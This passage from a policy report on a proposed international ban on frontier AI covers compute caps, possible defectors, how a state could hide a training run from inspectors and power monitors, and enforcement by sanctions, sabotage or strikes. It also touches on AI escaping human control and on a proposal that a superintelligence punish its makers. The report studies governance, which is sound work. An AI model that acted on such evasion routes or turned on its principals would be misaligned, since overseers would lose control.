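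Finke's calculation assumes that members can neither predict nor prevent the outsider's construction, and that the cap is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. Scher and colleagues' cap is far lower, so a country could exceed it without building a new data centre. Under their cap, whether a departing state keeps its chips matters more than the length of its notice period. Their draft requires the state to give up its chips or destroy them under supervision. A government leaving to build superintelligence would have strong reason to refuse, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

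Finke also suggests that the agreement end after five years unless members extend it. During those years, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. The time limit might make signing easier, but a government that wanted to resume could wait and refuse an extension. Scher and colleagues' draft has no end date.

If a treaty had no exit clause, a state might try to leave by claiming that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Finke thinks the most likely such change is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the Vienna Convention allows this argument only for changes the parties did not foresee, and a treaty with rules about outsiders would show that they had foreseen this one.

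### How much hardware it takes to break the cap

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴. Scaling that up gives a rough idea of what larger sites could do:

| Computing power, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach the 10²⁴ cap | Time for a run 1,000 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 16, the largest unmonitored cluster | 2 years | 2,000 years |
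| 10,000, a medium-sized data centre | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 81,000, Huawei's Horinger site | 3.5 hours | 5 months |
| 1.1 million, SpaceX's Colossus 2 | 15 minutes | 10 days |

These times are underestimates, because chips lose more of their capacity to communication as their number grows. But the differences are so large that this hardly affects the conclusion that many countries could break the cap within days, while far fewer could train a model to rival the best.

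### The United States

The United States could carry on most easily. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity and that its leading laboratories are six to nine months ahead of China's. Finke uses a lead of about seven months.

American companies design most AI chips but rely on TSMC to make them. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and other suppliers joined a ban that the United States rejected, they could cut off its supply of new chips. But existing chips would work for several more years, long enough to train several generations of models. A coalition therefore could not quickly hold the United States back by refusing to sell it hardware, and a ban without American support would leave most of the world's frontier development untouched.

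### China

China has the expertise and the electricity but far fewer chips. Researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks AI hardware, used satellite images to estimate how much power the computers at a Huawei campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, could use. They based the estimate on how much heat the cooling equipment on the roofs could remove. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the figure at 286 megawatts across four buildings, three of them already running.

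They then used Huawei's estimated sales to work out which chips the buildings probably contained. They estimated that the operating buildings held about 81,000 H100-equivalents, though the true figure could be from 36,000 to 141,000. Only two other Chinese sites they examined seem likely to match or slightly exceed this. Colossus 2, in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing power.

Huawei is unlikely to close the gap with Nvidia soon. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind through 2030. Chinese models are only months behind, partly because Chinese developers also use foreign chips, many of them rented in data centres abroad. ServerNews, a Russian trade site citing the South China Morning Post, put this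 rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, twelve times the capacity of the Horinger site. It reported in October that the figure would reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 aims at this rented capacity. Companies now need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to firms with headquarters or a parent company in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It is too early to measure the effect, but Rhodium Group has modelled two policies:

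- Strict enforcement would raise the American advantage in computing power from six times to twelve in 2027. By 2030 it would be anywhere from five to seventeen times, depending mostly on how quickly China can expand its own chip production.
- If the United States let Chinese firms rent through large American cloud companies, the advantage would peak at seven times in 2027 and fall to three or five times by 2030.

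The strict result also assumes a crackdown on smuggling and an end to licences for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China, so the rule alone would not produce it.

If other countries stopped developing frontier AI, China could probably continue with the chips it already has, but more slowly. Its companies would lose the computing capacity they rent abroad and could no longer learn from new American models. They might still reach today's frontier fairly soon but take much longer to go far beyond it.

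### A smaller state with imported chips

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes AI development as concentrated in a handful of countries, with the United States and China far ahead of the rest. A smaller state could still buy a large data centre. The United Arab Emirates, for example, has been building one with American chips. If such a state refused to join a ban, it could exceed Scher and colleagues' cap almost at once. It could also start from a powerful model that its developer had already published, which would save most of the work.

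Reaching the frontier would be harder. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, the larger run in the table would take three years, and the state could not easily replace chips that failed or became outdated. It would also need skilled researchers, most of whom work elsewhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, their closest competitor would catch up in a couple of years. That would be enough time to notice and respond, unless better training methods sharply reduced the number of chips needed.

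The United States already has some control over these buyers. The November rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned companies. Washington wanted the licences to stop chips from reaching China, but it could also use them to limit what these countries can build.

### What Washington and Beijing say

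As of early December 2026, neither the American nor the Chinese government has proposed halting its own frontier development. The United States aims to restrict China's access to American technology while selling it to other countries. BIS (2026), the US export control agency, says the new rule protects national security and that the United States is "committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology". In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, an American official, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI.

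American policy could still change. Rhodium Group describes a dispute over controls. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues that the United States can safely slow its own laboratories only if it slows China's too. Those who want fewer controls think tighter ones will push China to become self-sufficient sooner. Rhodium Group considers a muddled compromise most likely.

China talks more favourably about international rules. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI, though that is a much smaller step than a cap on training. Beijing is also trying to do without American chips. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, industry constraints and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress as well as on the largest models. That might make a limit on those models easier for China to accept,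 but China could equally see the limit as an attempt to preserve the American lead.

The two governments have agreed on one narrow restriction, saying in 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up a technology it was building, so the agreement is weak evidence of whether they would accept a cap. China is also trying to develop its own chips, which could make a later ban harder to enforce because members could no longer slow China down by cutting off foreign supplies.

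## Detecting a secret AI programme

A government training a frontier model in breach of a ban would need thousands of specialised chips, a place to put them, a lot of electricity and people with rare skills. But the training would not release anything like the CFC-11 that drifted from Chinese factories to monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan. Detection would depend mostly on the project's size, and the size needed to reach a given level of ability is shrinking.

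### What a training run leaves to observe

| Trace | Who can observe it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Chip makers, customs officers, banks | Buyers can resell chips |
| Buildings and cooling equipment | Satellites | AI data centres look much like other data centres |
| Electricity | Grid operators, inspectors with meters | A site may generate its own power |
| Skilled staff | Intelligence services, colleagues, whistleblowers | Loyal or frightened staff keep quiet |
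| Network traffic between chips | Inspectors with devices inside the building | Outsiders see almost none of it |

Chip purchases are probably the most useful of these traces because so few plants make the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 plants that make the most advanced chips. It recommends tracking chips from those plants instead of searching for secret data centres, since a missing chip is very hard to find later.

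Public records can reveal a good deal about the trade in restricted chips. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to identify three routes by which Nvidia's restricted chips probably reach China, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. UN inspectors similarly used suppliers' records to expose Iraq's biological weapons programme. But Kondi traced the chips only after they had got past American export controls.

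*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) tries to count the world's AI chips. Of the 20.2 million produced, 15.7 million can be traced to the companies that own them. Further work could probably trace most of the other 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, and it is too high to be reassuring. Nobody has shown that these chips are in secret data centres, and most are probably scattered among ordinary buyers.

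Satellite images can show a large building site, new power lines and rows of cooling units. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site relied on such images, but Epoch already knew where the site was and Huawei wasn't hiding it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that satellite images alone could distinguish AI data centres from other kinds.

### The same month of computing at two sizes

Suppose a chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that training uses 40 per cent of that speed. For a run of 10²⁶ operations:

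- Each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.
- Together, 100,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁹.
- Dividing 10²⁶ by 4 × 10¹⁹ gives 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days.
- If each chip and its share of the cooling and other equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs 140 megawatts.

The largest run that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow, 10²⁴ operations, is a hundred times smaller. 1,000 chips would complete it in the same 29 days and draw 1.4 megawatts.

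A government could hide the 1,000 chips in an ordinary building. They would fill a few dozen equipment racks, and many hospitals, factories and large offices have electricity supplies big enough to run them. It could not hide the 100,000 chips this way, because they would use as much electricity as roughly 130,000 American homes and would need a large substation and cooling equipment that a satellite could photograph. The government might still disguise such a site as a commercial data centre, or divide the work among several smaller sites, though that would be somewhat less efficient.

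A state could also try to avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. With 10,000 chips, the run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 290 days and draw 14 megawatts, which is unremarkable for a data centre. With 1,000 chips it would take eight years, and the result would be badly out of date by then unless everyone else had really stopped.

*How to Catch a GPU* concludes that if a government works at concealment, outsiders can't fully rule out a hidden site with the computing power of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) estimates that secretly training a model on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, released in 2024, while evading the draft treaty's controls would cost about $441 million. A run of 10²⁶ operations would cost several billion. The spending might reveal the project, because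 financial investigators are used to looking for payments split up to avoid attention, although $441 million is not much for a state.

### How better algorithms shrink the task

One method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) for measuring how fast training methods improve is to find the first later model that matches an older one's ability with less compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the improvement at roughly two to six times a year, relying on a 2024 study. Scher and Thiergart use a central figure of about three.

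| Yearly improvement | Time until a task that takes 10²⁶ operations takes 10²⁴ |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years |

At the central rate, with algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year, a model that needs 100,000 chips and 140 megawatts today would need 1,000 chips and 1.4 megawatts in a little over four years. New chips would cut the electricity needed even faster. Scher and Thiergart report that the work a chip does per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. Combined with better algorithms, that makes a 4.8-fold improvement a year, so the electricity needed would fall a hundredfold in about three years. A state under a chip embargo would benefit only from the better algorithms.

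*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives good reason to distrust such projections. It finds that the gains depend heavily on scale. An earlier estimate put the improvement over ten years at 22,000 times, but the paper's experiments and calculations support about 3,360. That is 2.25 times a year, at which rate the hundredfold reduction would take nearly six years. For very small runs, of 10¹⁶ operations, the improvement over the decade might have been only 20 times. Most of the progress came from two changes, the larger being the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Progress that arrives in jumps could stall for years or come all at once, and it could speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

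Any of these rates would undermine a fixed compute limit. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the treaty's members would have to lower the limit from 10²⁴ operations to 10²² within about four years to keep the same models out of reach. Ten chips drawing 14 kilowatts can complete a run of 10²² operations in about a month. Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep up to 16 chips outside a monitored building, so that allowance would have to fall too, and inspectors would be looking for equipment small enough to fit in a cupboard.

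The other remedy is to stop the improvements by restricting research, as the draft treaty does. This is harder to check than a limit on chips, because a few people can work out an idea and test it on modest equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to try, including a group aimed at covert projects, and ranks them by an informal judgement of their benefits and drawbacks. A partly effective research ban would still help, because halving the logarithmic rate at which the required compute shrinks doubles the time before the limit has to change.

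### Registers, inspections, usage records and protected reporting

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, an essay written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) warns that people who borrow from nuclear history often confuse two kinds of checking. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks that civilian nuclear material inside a country stays in civilian use. Arms control treaties let rivals check each other's weapons, through inspections or entirely from a distance. An AI ban would need something like both, because members would want to know what declared data centres were doing and whether undeclared ones existed.

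*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to detect a secret AI programme. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. The system is designed for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a run on 1,000 chips for 29 days would fall below that scale.

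Scher and Thiergart estimated how long each method would take to prepare, assuming governments wanted it:

| Method | What it would establish | Preparation, as estimated in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Who owns each chip and where it is | Under 1 year |
| Physical inspection | Whether the registered chips are there | Under 1 year |
| Usage records | What the operator says the chips did | Under 1 year |
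| Re-running parts of the recorded work | Whether those records are true | 1–5 years |
| Chips that report their own location | Whether a chip has moved | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-proof monitors attached to chips | What the chips are doing | 2–5 years |
| Whistleblower protection and interviews | Almost anything the staff know | Under 1 year |

The methods that would take less than a year to set up mostly use existing tools, but no international body applies them to AI. It would be easy to start a register of chips, but millions were sold before any register existed, so completing it would be hard. Inspectors would count a sample of chips at each site, check their serial numbers and install cameras to make sure nobody removed any.

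Usage records work rather like a company's accounts. The operator logs every job and, for each training run, keeps the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. An inspector picks a few stretches of the run, repeats them on separate computers and sees whether the results match. The operator then has to show that the chips had too little spare time for anything forbidden. A run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours:

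- A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so it must account for more than 90 per cent of them.
- A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million, so it must account for more than 99 per cent.

Checking what chips were used for is hard. They often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run reported as 10²⁵ operations may have used 50% more. A dishonest operator could therefore claim that its chips were repeating calculations when they were doing something else. Re-running the work to check also requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the model, and the United States and China have no such data centre.

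A cruder approach, which may be more practical, is for inspectors to divide a site into groups of, say, 128 chips and restrict the connections between groups. This would hinder training a large model, which requires passing huge amounts of data among thousands of chips, but still allow the site to answer users' questions, which takes only a small group. Inspectors could check the restrictions by looking at the cables and cameras, without reading any code. Scher and Thiergart thought existing technology would be enough, though the limits might hamper work with images and video, and new training methods that need less communication between chips could make them ineffective.

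Power readings now look more promising as a way to detect secret training than they did. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart suggested that a state might disguise training as ordinary use of a model by accepting a slowdown of about 20 per cent. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested attempts at disguise and found a much larger penalty. The most successful needed 93 per cent more computing to train an equally good model, and escaped detection in only about one run in seven after a day. A determined government might accept that, but it would need nearly twice as many chips or nearly twice as much time, and either would leave more to observe. The method works only at sites where a meter has been installed.

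Protected reporting needs no new technology. Treaty members could promise asylum to anyone who revealed a violation and provide a channel that the person's own government couldn't monitor. Inspectors could also interview researchers in a neutral country. Baker and colleagues consider these methods the closest to ready but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Soviet scientists exposed their country's biological weapons programme, but only about eighteen years after it expanded.

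### Access that reassures also exposes

Coe and Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the fear of cheating can't by itself explain why states make so few arms control agreements, since a state could always prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors would also learn other things about the state. An agreement must give them enough access to catch cheating without giving the inspecting state a dangerous military advantage, and sometimes no level of access does both.

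Their mathematical model shows how this happens. Suppose a state that cheats for a year has a 10 per cent chance of getting the weapon, which it values at 60 in some common unit. The state loses 1 by trying. It loses another 10 in benefits from the agreement if inspectors catch it trying or if it succeeds, because success is public.

- The expected gain from cheating is 10 per cent of 60, minus 1, which is 5.
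- If inspectors would notice 20 per cent of unsuccessful attempts, the chance of losing the benefits is 10 + (90 × 0.2) = 28 per cent, so the expected loss is 2.8 and cheating pays.
- If they would notice 60 per cent, the chance is 64 per cent and the expected loss is 6.4, so cheating doesn't pay.

In this example the agreement requires the better inspections. But if the access that raises detection to 60 per cent also shows the inspecting state where to strike, that state may prefer to break the agreement and attack. The state being inspected can foresee this and refuses the access.

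Coe and Vaynman use this to explain why Saddam Hussein obstructed inspectors when he had no forbidden weapons left to hide. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the office that concealed Iraq's weapons work also ran his personal security. American officials took his obstruction as evidence of weapons. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, since nobody could build one unnoticed. They failed to limit aircraft and armies. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, and Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how poorly prepared it was.

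A data centre drawing 140 megawatts is a bit like a battleship, which is hard to hide, while 1,000 chips in an office block are more like an aircraft factory, whose output is harder to check from outside. If that comparison is right, rivals could agree fairly easily to limit the largest training runs, but would need intrusive inspections to enforce a cap near 10²⁴ operations.

The 1963 dispute over nuclear testing shows how the trade-off can sink a treaty that both sides say they want. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site of a suspicious tremor, and every visit was also a chance to spy. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt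 a government could accept, and neither came from a seismologist, as Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative*.

Neither three nor seven inspections a year would have provided certainty. If there were 70 unexplained tremors in a year and one was a bomb, inspectors choosing at random would have had a 4 per cent chance of finding it with three visits and a 10 per cent chance with seven. They would have chosen better than that, but the difference between the offers was small compared with the doubt either would have left. The two governments also disagreed about how inspections would work and how to word the treaty. They gave up on a complete ban. Underground tests were the ones that needed inspectors, and the treaty they signed later that year left them out.

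Daley argues that AI makes this problem worse because fixing one part of it can aggravate another. Giving inspectors more access provides more assurance but exposes more valuable information. Restricting what they see protects that information but leaves doubt, which domestic opponents of the agreement can use to demand more access. Better AI tools for analysing the evidence don't solve this, because a tool that is better at spotting violations is also better at working out secrets from the same records.

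He has in mind an agreement in which the United States and China would only declare their large training runs. Even that might fail if a short lead in AI could become permanent, because the leader would have little reason to give warning. Each step of the argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it on a real negotiation. Still, there is a solid reason to think an AI agreement would be hard to verify, because the code that would prove compliance may itself be a data centre's most valuable secret. For the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, by contrast, American negotiators devised a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type without revealing the design of the others.

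Limiting the connections between groups of chips comes closest to that sensor, because it shows that the chips can't train a large model together but doesn't reveal what they are doing instead. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that would see everything and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to trust that party, and Iraq's experience makes such trust harder.

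### Would anyone find it in time?

Detection is useful only if it leaves other governments time to act. The optimistic case is that a secret programme has to stay hidden for much longer than the month that training takes. Before the final run, its managers must get chips, find a building and power supply, recruit experts from a small field, and work through many experiments and failed attempts. They will need new chips if they want to keep going. Each step can expose them. If five independent methods each had a 30 per cent chance of catching the project, at least one would succeed 83 per cent of the time. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* compares hiding an unapproved run from on-site inspectors to taking off from a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing.

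That comparison assumes the controller knows where the runway is. In the pessimistic case, a government already has the chips, perhaps bought before the ban and never registered. It puts a few thousand in buildings that nobody has reason to visit and staffs them with people whose families live under its control. The five methods are then no longer independent, since old chips leave no new purchases to trace and loyal staff weaken interviews, whistleblowing and espionage together. The programme may not need as much computing power as today's largest training runs, because it can wait for better algorithms. If it succeeds, the government can use the AI in secret, whereas Coe and Vaynman's model assumes that everyone learns of a successful weapon at once.

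The pessimistic case is more convincing for a project of 1,000 chips, and the optimistic case for one of 100,000. Investigators would probably discover a secret attempt to go well beyond the current frontier while it was being prepared, if a reasonably complete chip register existed before the ban began. Without a register, they would start with roughly a million missing chips. Panda notes that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political more than technical, and the same is true of a chip register. It needs hardly any new technology, and each year governments delay it, the number of chips they would later have to find grows.

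## Stopping a state that builds frontier AI despite a ban

Governments that discover a state building frontier AI in breach of a ban could, in order of severity, refuse to sell it chips and chipmaking tools, cut off other trade, sabotage its computers or attack its data centres. The United States has tried the mildest of these measures against China since 2022. This is the only real trial so far of using such measures to slow a state's AI development, and it is an imperfect one, because there is no ban to enforce and the United States aims to stay ahead of China.

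### Denying chips

Very few companies can make the best AI chips or the machines that produce them. If their governments block sales to a state, it has to smuggle chips, rent them abroad or make its own. The chips it already owns keep working, so blocking sales mainly stops it from adding more and replacing old ones.

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the equipment for making them, and it added more restrictions a year later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a description of these rules as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". American controls later spread from hardware to models, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A framework issued in January 2025 covered the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it that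 May, before its main obligations took effect, but kept the legal powers behind it. An official letter has since required Anthropic to get a licence before transferring its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person.

The chip rules govern sales but include no check on where a chip goes afterwards. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for anti-smuggling technology, cites an estimate that $1 billion worth of Nvidia's chips reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. In October 2026 American authorities arrested the owner of a Californian server business, whom they accuse of sending more than $300 million of equipment to China through Malaysia and Singapore. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) describes prosecutions involving relabelled goods and companies that looked legitimate. Investigators usually piece these routes together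 from shipping and payment records, months or years too late to stop the chips.

Nobody knows the full scale of the smuggling, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026) notes. In November 2026, 15 security and AI policy specialists asked the US Justice Department to examine whether Nvidia had "deliberately blinded itself" to it (*DOJ urged to investigate Nvidia over China chip smuggling* (2026)). A rough calculation shows what the billion-dollar estimate could mean for a ban:

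- Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each.
- At that price, $1 billion buys about 32,000 chips. Smugglers charge more, so the real number is probably lower.
- Used together, 32,000 chips could reach the draft treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ operations in about a day.

Smuggling on this scale would defeat a low cap on training, but it matters less in the race between the United States and China. Chinese companies rent about eight times as much computing power in foreign data centres as a full year of smuggling at that rate would supply. Washington left this route largely open for four years, until the licensing rule of November 2026.

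The controls may also have helped China's own chipmakers. *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026) puts their share of the country's AI server market at 41 per cent in 2025, and Nvidia's at 55 per cent, down from about 95 per cent in 2022. Those figures overstate the progress, because Nvidia could not legally sell its best products in China. Huawei's output also remains far below Nvidia's. But the captive market gives Chinese chipmakers revenue and experience, which would weaken any later embargo.

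Despite their weaker chips, Chinese developers are only months behind American ones. The controls have therefore probably deprived China of a good deal of computing power without keeping it far from the frontier. Nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. The US government has also tried less hard than one that feared for its survival would. Mills reports that the Commerce Department approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared to be empty.

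Denial should work better against a smaller state, which has no chip industry of its own. It would also work better if it began before the state had bought a large data centre.

### Making defection cost more than it gains

Broader sanctions are meant to make the project too expensive to continue, without interfering with it directly. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans among the steps that should normally come before any use of force. The nuclear cases suggest that threats of sanctions work best on governments that have not yet started a project and that depend on the countries making the threats.

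The possible reward from frontier AI makes it hard to deter a state with sanctions. Suppose a government thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of building AI worth $10 trillion to it. Its expected gain is $1 trillion, so sanctions would have to cost it more than that to deter it. If it thinks it has only an even chance of being punished, the sanctions would have to cost it more than $2 trillion. No coalition has ever imposed sanctions that large on a major economy, and the coalition's own members would bear part of the cost.

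In *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (2026), AI risk researcher David Manheim proposes that governments and the public agree that anyone who defects should lose more than they gained. The superintelligence the defector built would enforce this, rather than other states. If it shared ordinary human values, it would learn from its training data that people had widely condemned such treachery, and it might withhold rewards from its makers or even punish them. Building a superintelligence that did not share those values would be even more foolish.

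The proposal is weakest if the AI simply obeys its makers and doesn't care what they promised anyone else. Manheim replies that nobody could safely trust such a system, but a government willing to break a treaty might well disagree. The proposal is inexpensive and needs no inspectors, but it is a very speculative deterrent because leaders would have to fear punishment from something that does not exist yet.

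### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state with the only superintelligence would threaten every other state, because it could dominate them if it kept control of the system and would endanger everyone if it lost control. They therefore expect rivals to try to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

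The deterrence proposed in "Superintelligence Strategy" does not depend on a ban, and it would allow AI development that did not threaten to give one state dominance. It is mainly meant to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no people involved. A rival that detected one would begin with covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run. If that failed, it would turn to open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally attacks on targets unconnected with AI. Because each step is harsher than the last, the other side would have several chances to back down.

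In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the main critics of deterrence. They point out that AI projects are currently easy to disrupt because data centres are too large and hot to bury easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and powerful states could block the supply of chips for months or years.

Much of the debate is about whether a rival could tell when to act. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty, says that AI will take over research gradually, so no single moment will clearly justify an attack. The ability to do research also comes from general training, especially in programming, and even developers can't predict how capable their next model will be. A foreign government would know less than they do. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) also argues that reliable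 observation is harder than the proposal assumes.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a deterrent can be vague. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The example shows that vague threats can deter, but everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas automated research inside a company could go unnoticed. Hendrycks and Khoja also want rivals to open their projects to inspection, under threat of sabotage if necessary. MIRI calls this circular, since a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

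Sabotage might also achieve too little. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel reportedly built to destroy Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. AI developers save copies of a model as it trains, so after an attack they could restore the last good copy. In the war games that the essay describes, American and Chinese teams regularly slowed each other's projects through sabotage but never stopped them.

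Researchers at RAND raised a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or presses on until someone destroys it, so the threat of destruction gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a state that presses on must also spend heavily on protecting its computers, which reveals its intentions. That may deter a cautious government, but it is less likely to deter one that believes its survival depends on completing the project first.

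The most serious worry about MAIM is that it could start a war by mistake. Mazarr's RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, recalls an earlier warning about "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because each side could retaliate after being hit, so neither gained by striking first. MAIM, however, depends on striking first. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* also doubts the nuclear comparison. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that if AI projects became hard to hack, missiles would be the only way left to threaten them.

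Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence. They say the danger comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without their proposal, which at least lets states warn each other before they attack. They are probably right that states would consider sabotage anyway, but announcing sabotage in advance doesn't necessarily make it safer, because both sides would then watch for signs of an attack as well as progress.

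Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each hides, disperses and protects its own. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise against such protection, because a rival could take it as preparation for a bid for dominance. Mazarr's plan suits a world in which AI advances gradually and nobody gains a decisive lead. It would do nothing to enforce a ban, and well-hidden data centres would make a ban harder to verify.

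### Attacks on data centres

In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wrote in TIME that countries should agree to stop frontier AI development and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Scher and colleagues put that idea into a draft treaty, which lets any member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence that a state is building superintelligence or is about to. These include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes.

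The draft also limits the use of force, which must be necessary, proportionate and, outside emergencies, a last resort. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and may not use the attack to seize territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate. A state that has withdrawn from the treaty remains a legitimate target. Scher and colleagues base all this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, though many international lawyers would reject a claim of self-defence made so early.

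The procedure favours the two strongest members. The treaty's executive council can demand that a violator surrender its hardware, call for sanctions or recommend an attack, but either the United States or China can veto its decisions. If one of them were the violator, the other would have to act alone. The procedure could also be too slow. A member accused of cheating has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. In those five days, a member with 10,000 H100s could complete a training run more than one and a half times the legal limit.

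An attack would be most effective against a small state with one or two large data centres. A frontier data centre can take as little as four months to build, so bombing one might gain little time if the owner could buy more chips. If suppliers had already cut the owner off, the delay could last for years. No air strike can reliably destroy the trained model, because its owner can keep copies anywhere. Israel's attack on Osirak similarly left Iraq with its scientists and enriched uranium.

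Bombing the United States or China would be far more dangerous. Mazarr notes that each has hundreds of AI-related targets, which the other could not destroy without nuclear weapons. Even without such an attack, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.

Scher and colleagues describe gentler safeguards that members could install in advance, though their draft doesn't require them. American and Chinese officials could each hold a switch that permanently disabled the other country's chips. New chips could be designed to stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Or members could put their main data centres in other countries, which could confiscate them if a member left the treaty. Any of these would be much safer than an air strike. But each member would have to let a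 rival turn off machines its economy might depend on, and the locks on the chips would have to withstand their owner's attempts to remove them.

### The case that one defector is enough

The historical cases support very different expectations about an AI ban. The most pessimistic is that the ban fails as soon as one capable state ignores it.

A ban on biological weapons can still be useful when one state breaks it. Even while the Soviet Union was stockpiling anthrax, the restraint of other countries meant fewer weapons and fewer accidents. Superintelligence may be different. If a single project can produce AI that escapes human control or gives its owner lasting dominance, the restraint of every other state would not prevent the harm. It may even help the defector by removing its competition. History suggests that someone will defect. The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme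 while promising to abolish it, North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and He Jiankui edited human embryos without needing a government behind him.

Supporters of a ban accept much of this. Scher and colleagues write that a halt must cover every country, because otherwise the less cautious ones would continue. Opponents argue that a ban would put the leading country at a disadvantage. NIPP, an American defence research institute, argues that China is behind and would benefit if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up.

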